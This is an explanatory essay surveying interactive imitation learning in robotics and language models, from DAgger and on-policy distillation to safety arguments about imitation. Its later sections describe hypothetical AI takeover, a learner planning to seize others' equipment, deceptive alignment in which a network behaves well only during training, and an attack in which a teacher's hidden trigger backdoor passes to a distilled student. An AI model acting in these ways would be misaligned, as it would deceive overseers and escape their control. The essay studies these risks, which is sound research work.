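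In *DART*, the paper behind the blog post, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) measured how badly the learner behaves during training. On a simulated humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less reward than the expert. This is partly by design, since a learner that already behaved well would hardly need the labels.

Giving the expert a share $\beta$ of the control, as DAgger optionally does, is a poor remedy when the expert is a person, according to Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) in *HG-DAgger*. A driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time experiences something like a lag in the controls, and tends to overcorrect. Pilots can set off oscillations in an aircraft in a similar way. Switching between two controllers can also cause instability, even if each is stable on its own. A larger $\beta$ gives the person more authority and makes training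 safer, but at $\beta=1$ the method is just behaviour cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a satisfactory value always exists.

### Letting the person take over

Their own method, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), replaces the coin toss with the person's judgement:

$$\pi_i = g\,\pi^* + (1-g)\,\hat\pi_i ,$$

where $g$ is 1 from the moment the person takes over until they hand control back, and 0 otherwise. Only the person's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset, so every label comes from someone who was steering and could see the result.

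Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres, randomly in one lane or the other. All the policies started from the same 10,000 expert labels, and each method added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning. DAgger's performance became unstable in the later rounds, as the human's share of control fell. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag was degrading the labels by then, though they did not measure label quality directly.

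On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. A difference of one event of each kind is very weak evidence, and the researchers warn against reading much into the figures. DAgger also began with $\beta=0.85$, so its human driver was steering much of the time. DAgger and HG-DAgger were therefore two ways of sharing control between the driver and the policy, and neither involved labelling from a video.

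Kelly and colleagues used the moments when people took over to estimate which states were risky for the learner. They measured how much the learner's several networks disagreed at each intervention, and set a threshold at the average over the last quarter of interventions. In simulation, the trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started from states above it.

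Takeover makes training safer only if the person reacts in time. Kelly and colleagues exclude tasks in which a human can't quickly recognise danger and respond. The dataset also has no labels for the moments just before a takeover, when the learner was making its mistake, so the learner learns how to recover from a mistake but only indirectly how to avoid one.

### An intervention as a penalty

RLIF, a method from Luo and colleagues, uses the moments just before a person intervenes by giving the last action before each intervention a reward of −1. Reinforcement learning can also pass this penalty back to the earlier actions that led to that point. RLIF takes less work from the person than labeling every frame of a video with the right action.

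RLIF's performance depends heavily on when the expert intervenes. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the level of a reference expert. On a simulated task of turning a pen in a robot hand, RLIF averaged 78 when the simulated expert stepped in after poor actions. When the expert intervened at random, it averaged 35, below HG-DAgger's 54. RLIF's advantage also depends on the expert's skill. On a one-legged hopper with an expert at 15% of the reference level, RLIF scored 108, HG-DAgger 25 and DAgger 20. On a two-legged walker with an expert slightly above the reference level, one version of HG-DAgger scored 113 and RLIF 109, a difference within the uncertainty.

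These interventions came from a formula, so Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. Using camera images, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, reaching a 100% success rate after six rounds and about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. The person's timing was evidently good enough for these tasks. However, the learner still has to act badly before anyone can intervene, and Luo and colleagues leave the safety of this exploration to future work.

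### Noise in the demonstrations

By adding noise to ordinary demonstrations, DART avoids running the unfinished policy at all. The noise should resemble the errors the learner will make, but those aren't known until training is over. DART therefore starts with a few demonstrations, trains a policy on them, and compares its actions with the expert's on the recorded states. For continuous controls, the covariance of the noise (its size and direction) is

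$$\hat\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))(\hat\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^\top\big],$$

which DART scales up or down to match a guess at the final policy's total error. For example, suppose the learner's typical error is 0.2 in steering and 0.1 in speed, and the two are unrelated. The variances are then 0.04 and 0.01. If the guess is three times the measured total, the noise has variances of 0.12 and 0.03, or typical disturbances of about 0.35 and 0.17.

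Laskey and colleagues justify this with a bound on covariate shift that contains the KL divergence between the learner's runs and the expert's. If the expert is deterministic and the learner deviates at all, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Adding Gaussian noise to the expert's actions makes the divergence finite, because the noisy expert could in principle take any action.

On four simulated walking and running robots, DART performed as well as DAgger. With the humanoid, it needed a third of the computing time, and reward during data collection was only 5% below the expert's, compared with at least 80% below for DAgger. The choice of noise mattered, because equal noise in every direction worked badly and produced unsafe policies.

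Four people then taught a robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other objects in a cupboard, with 40 demonstrations per method. Policies cloned without added noise succeeded 49% of the time. The rate was 79% when the noise was scaled to three times the learner's measured error, but fell to 72% at six times, perhaps because so much noise made demonstrating difficult. The study had no DAgger condition, so it doesn't show that people teach better with DART than with labels given afterwards.

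A bed-making robot shows more clearly what the noise adds. One of its policies had to decide whether a grasp of the sheet had worked or needed another try. The cloned policy's training data contained hardly any failed grasps, so it couldn't recognise one. When the researchers put unfamiliar objects on the bed, the robot trained with DART covered 97% of the bed with the sheet, and the cloned one covered 63%. But small noise produces only small failures, so a learner that strays far from the expert's path will still reach states that have no labels.

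### How robots collect corrections now

Recent work on real robots mostly lets people take the controls. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes methods that query the expert for labels, methods in which the robot requests help, and methods in which the person decides when to take over. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a clothes-folding system, is typical of the third group. An operator watches the robot, takes full control if it becomes unsafe, unstable or clearly inefficient, and returns it to a workable state. In *RaC* (2025), operators step in when failure looks imminent, rewind the robot to a familiar state, and then complete the current part of the task, so the learner gets examples of retrying as well as correcting.

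Taking over from the robot also causes problems with the labels. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, point out that when a robot is pressing on an object, the person taking control cannot instantly match its force, so the recording contains unintended jerks. In their alternative, the policy keeps running while the person pushes gently on a handle attached to the arm, and a small second network learns to add these pushes to the original policy's movements.

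They collected 50 correction episodes with each method and ran 20 trials per condition on two tasks, flipping a book upright on a shelf and fitting a belt onto two pulleys. The success rates below are calculated from the gains they report. Both correction conditions use the same kind of second network.

| | Book | Belt |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 40% | 20% |
| Corrections by takeover | 55% | 40% |
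| Corrections by gentle pushes | 100% | 70% |

The difference on the book task is too large to be luck. The difference on the belt task, 14 successes against 8, is suggestive at most. Policies trained on takeover data sometimes made large, erratic movements, such as pulling the fingers back before the book stood up. This supports the general worry that the way a person gives corrections can spoil them, though the researchers were testing their own invention and did not include labelling from a video.

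How the corrections were used in training mattered as much. Fine-tuning the original policy on corrections alone made it worse by 30 percentage points on the book and 15 on the belt, averaged over the data collection methods. Retraining on all the data, as DAgger does, changed little, presumably because the 150 original demonstrations outweighed the corrections.

Frequent updates did even worse. When Xu and colleagues updated the second network after every ten new episodes, the person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every time, whereas a policy updated once on 50 episodes succeeded every time. The DART blog post had warned of the opposite danger, that one large update can change the policy so much that its old data is out of date. The failure with small updates looks like the instability that Cheng and Boots analysed, but it may equally come from the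 network forgetting its earlier training, the explanation Xu and colleagues consider.

Another drawback of takeover, according to *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), is that someone has to watch each robot continuously. In that paper, the robot requests help when the measured forces differ from the predicted ones, so one expert can supervise several robots. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also lets the learner request help, and in simulation its requests were concentrated where data were scarce and errors likely. An older method, ThriftyDAgger, kept requesting help in states that were already familiar to the learner. ThriftyDAgger depends on how well the robot estimates novelty and risk, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, so a robot that is wrong but confident will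 not request help.

Some systems no longer treat a correction as the right answer. *BEE* (2026) observes that people correct consistently along some dimensions of a movement and variably along others, much as the students reproduced their rotations better than their extensions. It predicts how variable a correction will be in each dimension, and keeps the policy close to the human only in the dimensions where people are consistent. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) returns to labelling after the fact, but without asking the person for further input. Its tomato-picking experiment used 5,700 samples of human correction and 19,200 of the robot's unaided behaviour. A policy trained with new labels for the robot's own actions succeeded more often than policies trained to imitate those actions unchanged.

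## Language models trained on their own outputs

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Generating text is therefore a series of actions, like steering, where the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far and the action is the next token. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict each token of human-written text from the ones before it, which is behaviour cloning. But when the model generates text, it continues its own output, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Researchers who work on text call this form of covariate shift "exposure bias".

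DAgger would have the model write text and then ask an expert for the next token. But the people who wrote the training text aren't available to say how they would continue what the model wrote.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to get a similar benefit without an expert. They cite DAgger as a related idea. Before predicting each token of a training sentence, the model receives the real previous token with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise one it has produced itself. Training starts with $\epsilon$ near 1 and lowers it over time, much as DAgger lowers the expert's share of control. The target at each position is always the token from the original sentence.

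| | Image captions (BLEU-4, higher is better) | Speech (error rate, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens only | 28.8 | 46.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 34.5 |
| The model's own tokens only | 11.2 | 35.8 |

BLEU-4 measures overlap with captions that people wrote. The speech figure for scheduled sampling is the best result from three schedules. Scheduled sampling also won a captioning competition in 2015. But a model that saw only its own tokens during training wrote very poor captions, and when it had to produce the grammatical structure of a sentence, it often produced an invalid tree. Bengio and colleagues explain that such a model has a hard time learning the task.

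Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, found a more basic problem, which is that the method's objective has the wrong optimum. His proof uses sequences of two symbols. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of the first and second symbols in the data, $Q_1$ the model's distribution for the first symbol, and $Q_{2\mid z}$ its distribution for the second after it has written $z$. When the model sees only its own first symbol, the objective is, up to a constant,

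$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,Q_1)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_2\,\|\,Q_{2\mid z}) .$$

The second term is smallest when $Q_{2\mid z}=P_2$ for every $z$. The best model under this objective therefore ignores what it has just written.

Suppose half the training sequences are AA and half are BB. The model writes its own first letter, say A, but the target for the second letter still comes from a training sequence, so it is equally likely to be A or B. The model therefore learns to pick the second letter at random, and half the time it writes AB or BA, neither of which appears in the data. A model that always repeated its first letter would do the task perfectly, but its prediction would differ from the target half the time, so its logarithmic loss would be infinite.

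For intermediate values of $\epsilon$, the best model under the objective writes a mismatched pair with probability $(1-\epsilon)/2$, which is 5% at $\epsilon=0.9$ and 25% at $\epsilon=0.5$.

This failure occurs with a model of any size, even with unlimited data, whereas the failures in the tree and the two-step problem occur only when the learner is too simple to copy the expert. The target depends on the original first letter, which the model no longer sees, so the model learns an average of the possible targets, as learners do when the expert has information they lack.

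The method still won a competition. Huszár speculates that training stopped well before it reached the optimum, and that the schedule and the choice of model happened to produce a better result than plain cloning. Noisy inputs may also explain part of the gain. When Bengio and colleagues replaced tokens with random words instead of the model's own, the caption score still rose from 28.8 to 29.2.

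Old targets do no harm in the speech task because each belongs to a particular moment of sound, so it is still correct after the model makes a mistake. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the model trained on its own tokens learned to rely on the sound and ignore its earlier predictions. Huszár's proof predicts this strategy, which is reasonable for this task.

DAgger avoids the problem because the expert chooses the next letter based on what the model wrote. If the training sequence is AA and the model writes B first, scheduled sampling still gives A as the next target, but an expert who knows the rule gives B. Similarly, if the original sentence is "Thank you very much" and the model begins with "Thanks", scheduled sampling's target for the second word is "you", whereas an expert would continue with "very much" or "a lot". Huszár's result is therefore a counterexample to using DAgger's states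 without its expert labels, not to DAgger itself.

For some tasks, a program can compute the new label. Bengio and colleagues mention an earlier parser by Goldberg and Nivre that adapts its target labels to the decisions it has already made. No rule can do this for text in general, but a second language model can supply the labels.

### A stronger model as the expert

In on-policy distillation, the learner writes a response and a stronger model scores every token of it. The literature calls the two models the student and the teacher. Kevin Lu gives a clear account of the method in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), which names DAgger as an inspiration. If $s$ is the text so far, $\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert, the loss for the next token is

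$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)\big].$$

Lu's version estimates this from the one token the learner wrote. If the learner gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the expert gives it 0.01, the penalty is $\ln 50$, about 3.9. If the expert gives it 0.9, the learner gets a bonus of 0.59. Reinforcement learning then makes penalised tokens less likely and rewarded ones more likely. Other versions compare the two models on several candidate tokens or on the whole vocabulary, as *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes.

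In on-policy distillation, as in DAgger, the learner's outputs determine the states, and the expert evaluates what the learner does there. In the AA and BB example, the expert penalises a B after an A regardless of what the training sequences contained. However, DAgger would record the expert's preferred token and keep it, while on-policy distillation scores the learner's token and then moves on to fresh text. A learner that gives the right token a probability of 0.001 will write it about once in a thousand visits, and can be rewarded for it only then. Lu therefore first trains the learner on text written by the expert. On-policy distillation also needs the expert's probabilities, which the owners of closed models may not provide.

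This loss is called the reverse KL divergence because ordinary cloning uses the same two distributions in the opposite order. Huszár argued in 2015 that the reverse order suits models meant to produce realistic text. Cloning pushes a limited model to cover everything in the data, even if it also writes things that nobody would write. With the reverse order, the model learns to avoid unlikely text but may lose some of the variety. Huszár considered this loss impractical because it requires a probability for every possible text, which a set of samples doesn't give. A stronger model can provide those probabilities.

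The advantage is smaller when training treats each token separately, as Lu's does. Suppose a learner cannot remember its first letter, and the expert repeats the first letter with probability 0.99. Measured over the whole text, always writing AA has a loss of about 0.70, compared with about 1.61 for choosing both letters at random. But when each letter is trained separately, the loss on the first letter is lowest if the learner writes A half the time. The best choice for the second letter is then also half and half, so the learner again writes AB or BA in half its attempts.

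The cause is the same as in Cheng and Boots's two-step problem, where training ignored how an action affected later states. Lu says it would be more correct mathematically to count later penalties against each token, but he found that this did not improve results in practice.

### What the method achieves

Lu tested the method on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 60% after cloning on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70%. Lu estimates that cloning alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and that distillation takes 9 to 30 times less computation. The exact ratio is uncertain because the estimate extrapolates from a trend. The Qwen3 Technical Report had shown a similar advantage over reinforcement learning, with distillation scoring 74.4% after 1,800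 hours of processor time and reinforcement learning scoring 67.6% after 17,920.

On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model has lost. Lu trained a Qwen3 model on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original model as the expert then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

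By contrast, Lu found that cloning a model on responses sampled from itself made it worse at following instructions. This happened at every practical learning rate, even though such training should change nothing on average. He suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates move the model away from its starting point, and the rest of the data then no longer match the current model. A fixed expert would keep correcting this drift.

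Lu also shows how an expert graded one wrong answer. The question asks how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the answer is none, because they melt. The learner did arithmetic instead. The expert penalised the tokens that led to this mistake, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. Similarly, the car at the bottom of the cliff drives straight, just as the expert would. The learner can still improve, because the penalty applies to the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. However, the size of the penalty depends on how unlikely the token is under the expert, and a step that ruins the answer may be only slightly unlikely.

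### Teacher hacking

Lu calls the reverse KL loss "unhackable", in the sense that text with a low loss always has a high probability under the expert. But the expert may be wrong. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) defines teacher hacking as training that brings the learner closer to the expert but further from the behaviour the expert is meant to represent.

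To measure this, the researchers needed to know the right behaviour exactly, so they used a third model, the oracle, to define it. The expert and the learner were smaller models, both first trained on a limited number of the oracle's responses. The researchers then trained the learner for 50 passes through the data to match the expert on summarisation, translation and following instructions. They tracked its distance from the expert and from the oracle on prompts it had not seen in training.

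Teacher hacking occurred when the learner trained on a fixed set of responses that the expert had written in advance. The learner's distance from the expert kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. In ordinary overfitting, the learner would also have stopped getting closer to the expert on new prompts. Hacking did not occur when either the expert or the learner wrote fresh responses during training. Since fresh responses from the expert were enough, preventing hacking did not require letting the learner choose the states. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the data, and found that more varied prompts or a larger fixed dataset also helped.

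So this is a failure of repeated cloning, which on-policy distillation in its usual form avoids. To save computing time, some newer systems store the learner's text and the expert's scores once and train on them repeatedly, which gives up part of that protection. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that an unreliable score can then influence the learner over many updates. DAgger also reuses its labels, but it keeps adding new ones.

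Training on freshly generated text doesn't prevent a learner from copying the expert's faults. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the expert has a hidden flaw that makes it behave harmfully when a prompt contains a certain trigger. A clean learner acquired the flaw after distillation on prompts that included the trigger. It also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The attacker had to control both the expert and some of the prompts, and the survey doesn't present the attack as evidence that such flaws arise by themselves.

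### Experts that read unfamiliar text

DAgger's guarantee needs an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes. A language model may be poor at this because its training rarely includes another model's unfinished, mistaken reasoning. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stopped learners partway through mathematics problems and asked the expert to finish each attempt. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers before and after the expert had the extra training described below.

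| Share of the learner's attempt kept | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, adapted | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 7B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 54.4 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The first expert lost more than half its accuracy when it started from the middle of the learner's attempt. It still did better than the learner, which solved about 12% of the problems by itself, so the expert could repair some of the learner's mistakes.

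Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't test the experts on beginnings the experts had written themselves, so longer inputs or harder continuations could explain part of the decline. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that when the beginning came from an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the expert's accuracy fell markedly as the beginning grew longer. *O$^2$PD* (2026) found that starting from more of the expert's text improved a learner's performance, while starting from more of the learner's text worsened the expert's. Length alone would not explain why the effect depends on who wrote the text. The quality of the reasoning probably does, since starting with half of a good solution makes a problem easier.

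These experiments measure whether the expert reaches the right answer, but distillation uses the expert's probability for each token. An expert may give a wrong next step a low probability even if it can't finish the problem. It may also give a wrong step a high probability because the text so far makes that step likely, as with the ice cubes. The label then trains the learner to produce the usual continuation of such a text instead of the correct one.

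Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to first train the expert to continue the learner's unfinished attempts, with a reward for each correct final answer. This made both experts much better at recovering, although Qwen3-4B became worse at solving problems from the beginning. Learners trained by the adapted experts scored higher in all three pairings tested. With Qwen3-4B as the expert, the learner's average rose from 31.5% to 35.3%. With the DeepSeek expert, adaptation increased the learner's gain from distillation from only 0.6 points to 3.7. The method requires problems with checkable answers, so like several earlier repairs it depends on a task reward.

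Other methods do not change the expert and use less of the learner's text. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the whole response when the learner succeeds and only on the beginning when it fails. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) starts from the expert's earlier steps and lets the learner write only the current one. With one expert, prefix replay raised the learner's score on AIME'24 from 28.3% to 36.7%. On search tasks, where the experts handled the learner's text well, it did about as well as ordinary on-policy distillation.

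The states a learner visits are the most relevant ones for training, but they can also be the ones where the expert's advice is worst, which limits DAgger's central idea. The best compromise between relevance and good advice depends on the expert, and a high test score isn't enough to identify a good expert. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the expert and learner also need compatible ways of thinking, and that the expert must offer abilities the learner hasn't already met in training.

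### Corrections over many turns

Language models also work as agents, which take actions such as opening files or running tests, read the results, and decide what to do next. A software agent may take up to 80 such turns to fix one bug, so an early mistake can affect many later turns. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the histories of cloned agents with those of their expert in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. The gap between them narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30, and then kept growing.

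In Lauffer and colleagues' method, the learner starts work on a bug and the expert takes over at a random turn. The expert isn't told that another model did the earlier work. In one example, the learner failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix. Lauffer and colleagues keep only the runs whose final code passes the tests, and train the learner only on the expert's turns. They acknowledge that the method loses DAgger's no-regret guarantee, because the expert's actions determine the states after the switch.

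The main comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and a learner with 32 billion parameters. The learner solved 31.2% before training, about 34.4% after cloning on 2,000 expert runs, and 39.0% after training on 961 expert runs and 961 corrected ones. The 4.6-point gain over cloning is about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two tests as independent, so it is encouraging but not decisive.

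When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter learner on its own turns in the corrected runs, its best score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which removed nearly all the benefit of the corrections. Training the learner on runs it had completed alone also made it much worse, even though all of those runs had succeeded. In Lu's experiment, too, a model got worse after cloning its own output.

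Runs that passed the tests also weren't always worth copying. Some agents read the same files repeatedly and still fixed an easy bug. A smaller learner that scored 13.3% on a related benchmark before training fell to 11% when its training data included such runs and rose to 17% when they were removed.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* follows the original algorithm more closely and uses its optional mixing, applied to whole turns. The results are the percentages solved of 466 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

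| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger with turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger performed best at both model sizes. Its lead over on-policy distillation is between 1 and 1.5 standard errors at each size, while its lead over cloning is more secure, at least for the larger model. The researchers attribute the advantage over distillation to a better start, because a weak learner working alone soon gets into hopeless situations, and the expert can then give feedback only on those. After 3,000 training samples, the smaller DAgger agent solved 20 of 100 test problems and the smaller distilled agent solved 13.

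They also report that the smaller distilled agent was prone to repeating itself, with loops in 44% of the runs in which it submitted no solution. But it failed to submit in only 1.5% of its runs, or about seven, so the 44% represents roughly three runs, too few for the comparison to be good evidence about looping.

Runs can still fail after the expert takes over. Lauffer and colleagues chose one set of bugs because language models were known to be able to fix them. On that set, corrected runs succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 36% for the learner's own runs. On a second, harder set, only 12% of the corrected runs passed the tests. The filter discards the rest, so the learner sees corrections mainly for mistakes that the expert could still undo.

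## Interactive imitation as a safe default for advanced AI

Some AI safety researchers want advanced systems to imitate people because imitation seems to limit what they would try to do. A program trained to get results may get them in a way nobody intended, but a faithful copy of a person does only what that person would do. On Arbital, Christiano writes that you can be quite confident a mimic won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world, unless you would do so in its place. But he adds that most realistic systems can't mimic a person exactly in any rich domain, so imitation has to be safe even when the copy is imperfect.

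"Safe" here can mean that a system doesn't pursue harmful ends, or that it doesn't do damage through incompetence. Someone on their first driving lesson usually means no harm but might crash through inexperience, while a skilled getaway driver is unlikely to crash but is helping criminals escape.

### Why a good imitation would not seize control

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the claim about ends against the most extreme failure, an AI that takes control of humanity and then causes or allows its extinction. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that did both would be a very poor imitation of anyone. Since training pushes a learner towards being indistinguishable from people, anyone who expects such a catastrophe has to explain carefully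 how training would fail so badly.

One weakness of this argument is that history only shows what people have done with the powers they had. Nobody knows what a typical person would do with abilities that no one has ever had. This matters less if the learner's abilities stay close to those of the people it imitates, but its speed and the number of its copies could by themselves give it unusual influence.

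Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. Four of them concern what might go on inside a very good predictor.

- The Attention Director Argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), is that a good predictor has to choose what to think about, and that the part making these choices could predict better if it controlled more resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part only needs a model of the computation it runs in, so it would have no reason to think its choices affect the outside world.
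- The Rational Subroutine Argument, also from Yudkowsky (2023), is that a program able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which could plan to gain control. They reply that the planner only outputs a plan, and that nobody has shown why another part of the program would carry it out.
- The Cartesian Demon Argument, from Christiano (2016), is that a predictor may take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will slip in a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. They reply that a simpler hypothesis explains the same data without these beings.
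- The Character Destiny Argument, from Gwern Branwen (2022), is that a text predictor may conclude it is writing the story of an AI that takes over, and continue the story. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that works in the real world, so an imitation of one wouldn't either.

The remaining two, the Simplicity of Optimality Argument and the Deceptive Alignment Argument, describe a learner that matches people during training but behaves differently from them later.

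### Planning without human limits

The Simplicity of Optimality Argument comes from David Krueger's short post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a flexible program that favors simple explanations and is trained to imitate their decisions should learn something like their planning process. It probably won't learn that process exactly, so it may plan for ends that people don't share, and such a planner often has reason to gather resources or avoid interference. In Krueger's example, a person plans a limited number of steps ahead, and the program infers the same process without the limit.

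Suppose an office worker plans ten days ahead. They can complete one unit of work a day, or spend 20 days gaining control of other people's equipment and then complete three units a day. Over ten days, working yields 10 units and taking the equipment yields none. Over 100 days, working yields 100 units and taking the equipment yields 240. A program that has learned how the worker compares plans, but not the ten-day limit, would take the equipment.

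Whether training corrects this depends on the data. If the worker had the chance to take the equipment on every recorded day and never did, a program without the limit would predict the records badly. If the chance first comes after training, programs with and without the limit both fit the records, and a preference for simpler programs may favour the one without it.

Cohen and Hutter think a learner can use the records to distinguish imitating a human from acting optimally. They take the opposing argument to be that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner may adopt the optimal version for some tasks. They reply that a learner has to explain all its data, and an explanation in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would be cumbersome. No person has ever taken over the world to ensure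 a result, so even very thorough human work is evidence against the optimal version. They also expect an advanced algorithm to make a small change to its model if that would explain the data better.

The counterexamples to DAgger are relevant to this last expectation. In the tree and the two-step problem, training missed a better available imitation even though the labels were correct. However, these learners are far simpler than an advanced imitator, and their errors do not resemble power-seeking.

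In the discussion of Krueger's post, a commenter suggests another safeguard, a second program meant to distinguish the learner's actions from the person's. If the learner seized the AI laboratory by force, which the person would never do, the second program would detect the difference. For subtler plans, it might have to inspect the learner's internal workings. Krueger replies that he doesn't expect an ideal version of this program to be ready in time for the systems people may build in the coming decades. He also warns that supervised learning can give a "false sense of confidence". It only optimizes performance on the current example, so it seems to create no incentive to influence the world, but the program it produces may act as if it had one.

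Krueger is quite uncertain how much the problem matters. He notes that small errors may be harmless, and that developers could choose a class of models that excludes planners. If a learner is trained on a wide range of human decisions, I think Cohen and Hutter have the better argument, because so many of those decisions show human limits. Krueger's argument is stronger for situations unlike any in the data, and covariate shift can lead a learner into such situations.

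### A learner that behaves well only in training

According to the Deceptive Alignment Argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), part of a neural network might have its own goal and understand its situation. This part would make the network predict people accurately during training, so that training wouldn't alter it, and then pursue its goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, not imitation.

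They also doubt that such a part would understand its situation. In ordinary training, the network predicts actions that people have already taken, so it never observes its outputs affecting the world. A goal-directed part would therefore have no need to believe in a world that continues after the current calculation. It would also be unlikely to survive training. Its only useful work there would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A constant could do that just as well, so training should gradually replace it with one. They don't consider this argument conclusive because it depends on the network's architecture, such as whether the two parts share parameters.

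The point about beliefs seems weaker for interactive imitation, because DAgger's learner acts during training and its actions determine the states it meets next. If it can see the history of a run, it has evidence that its outputs affect later inputs. A network trained on old records lacks that evidence. The other point still applies, since the expert's labels reward only accurate imitation. So training on the learner's own states helps with covariate shift, but it may remove one of the reasons for trusting an advanced learner's aims.

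### A learner that asks before it acts

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an interactive method for environments that don't restart. They note that earlier theory, including DAgger's, assumes restarts. A driving program can learn by crashing only if it gets a new car after each crash, and a program that answers emails for a sales representative can't restart its relationship with a client.

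Their learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the expert, each of which gives a probability for every action after any history. It weights them by how well they have predicted the expert's choices. It then uses only the hypotheses whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability $\theta$ the learner lets the expert choose.

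For example, suppose it takes two hypotheses about a driver seriously.

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Learner acts alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.8, so the learner asks the driver with probability 0.2. If hypothesis 1 is true, the car goes left with probability $0.5+0.2\cdot0.7=0.64$, straight with probability 0.36, and never right.

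The learner never chooses an action by itself more often than the expert would, as long as the true hypothesis is among those it takes seriously. Asking the expert adds at most $\theta$ times the expert's probability of that action, so no action is more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be with the expert in charge. In the example, going straight is exactly 1.2 times as likely. These factors multiply over a run, so if the query probabilities never add up to more than 5, no event becomes more than $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the expert would then have at most about a one-in-6,700 chance.

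The general theorem doesn't assume such a limit on queries. Let $p$ be the probability of some bad event within $t$ steps if the expert makes every decision. With the learner, the probability that the event happens while the true hypothesis stays in contention is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\frac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3},\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

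where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the weight the true hypothesis has at the start. As $p$ shrinks towards zero, so does the bound, although very slowly. The probability that the true hypothesis ever drops out of contention is at most $\alpha/w$. The quantity $s$ also limits the querying, because the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all steps is at most $s$.

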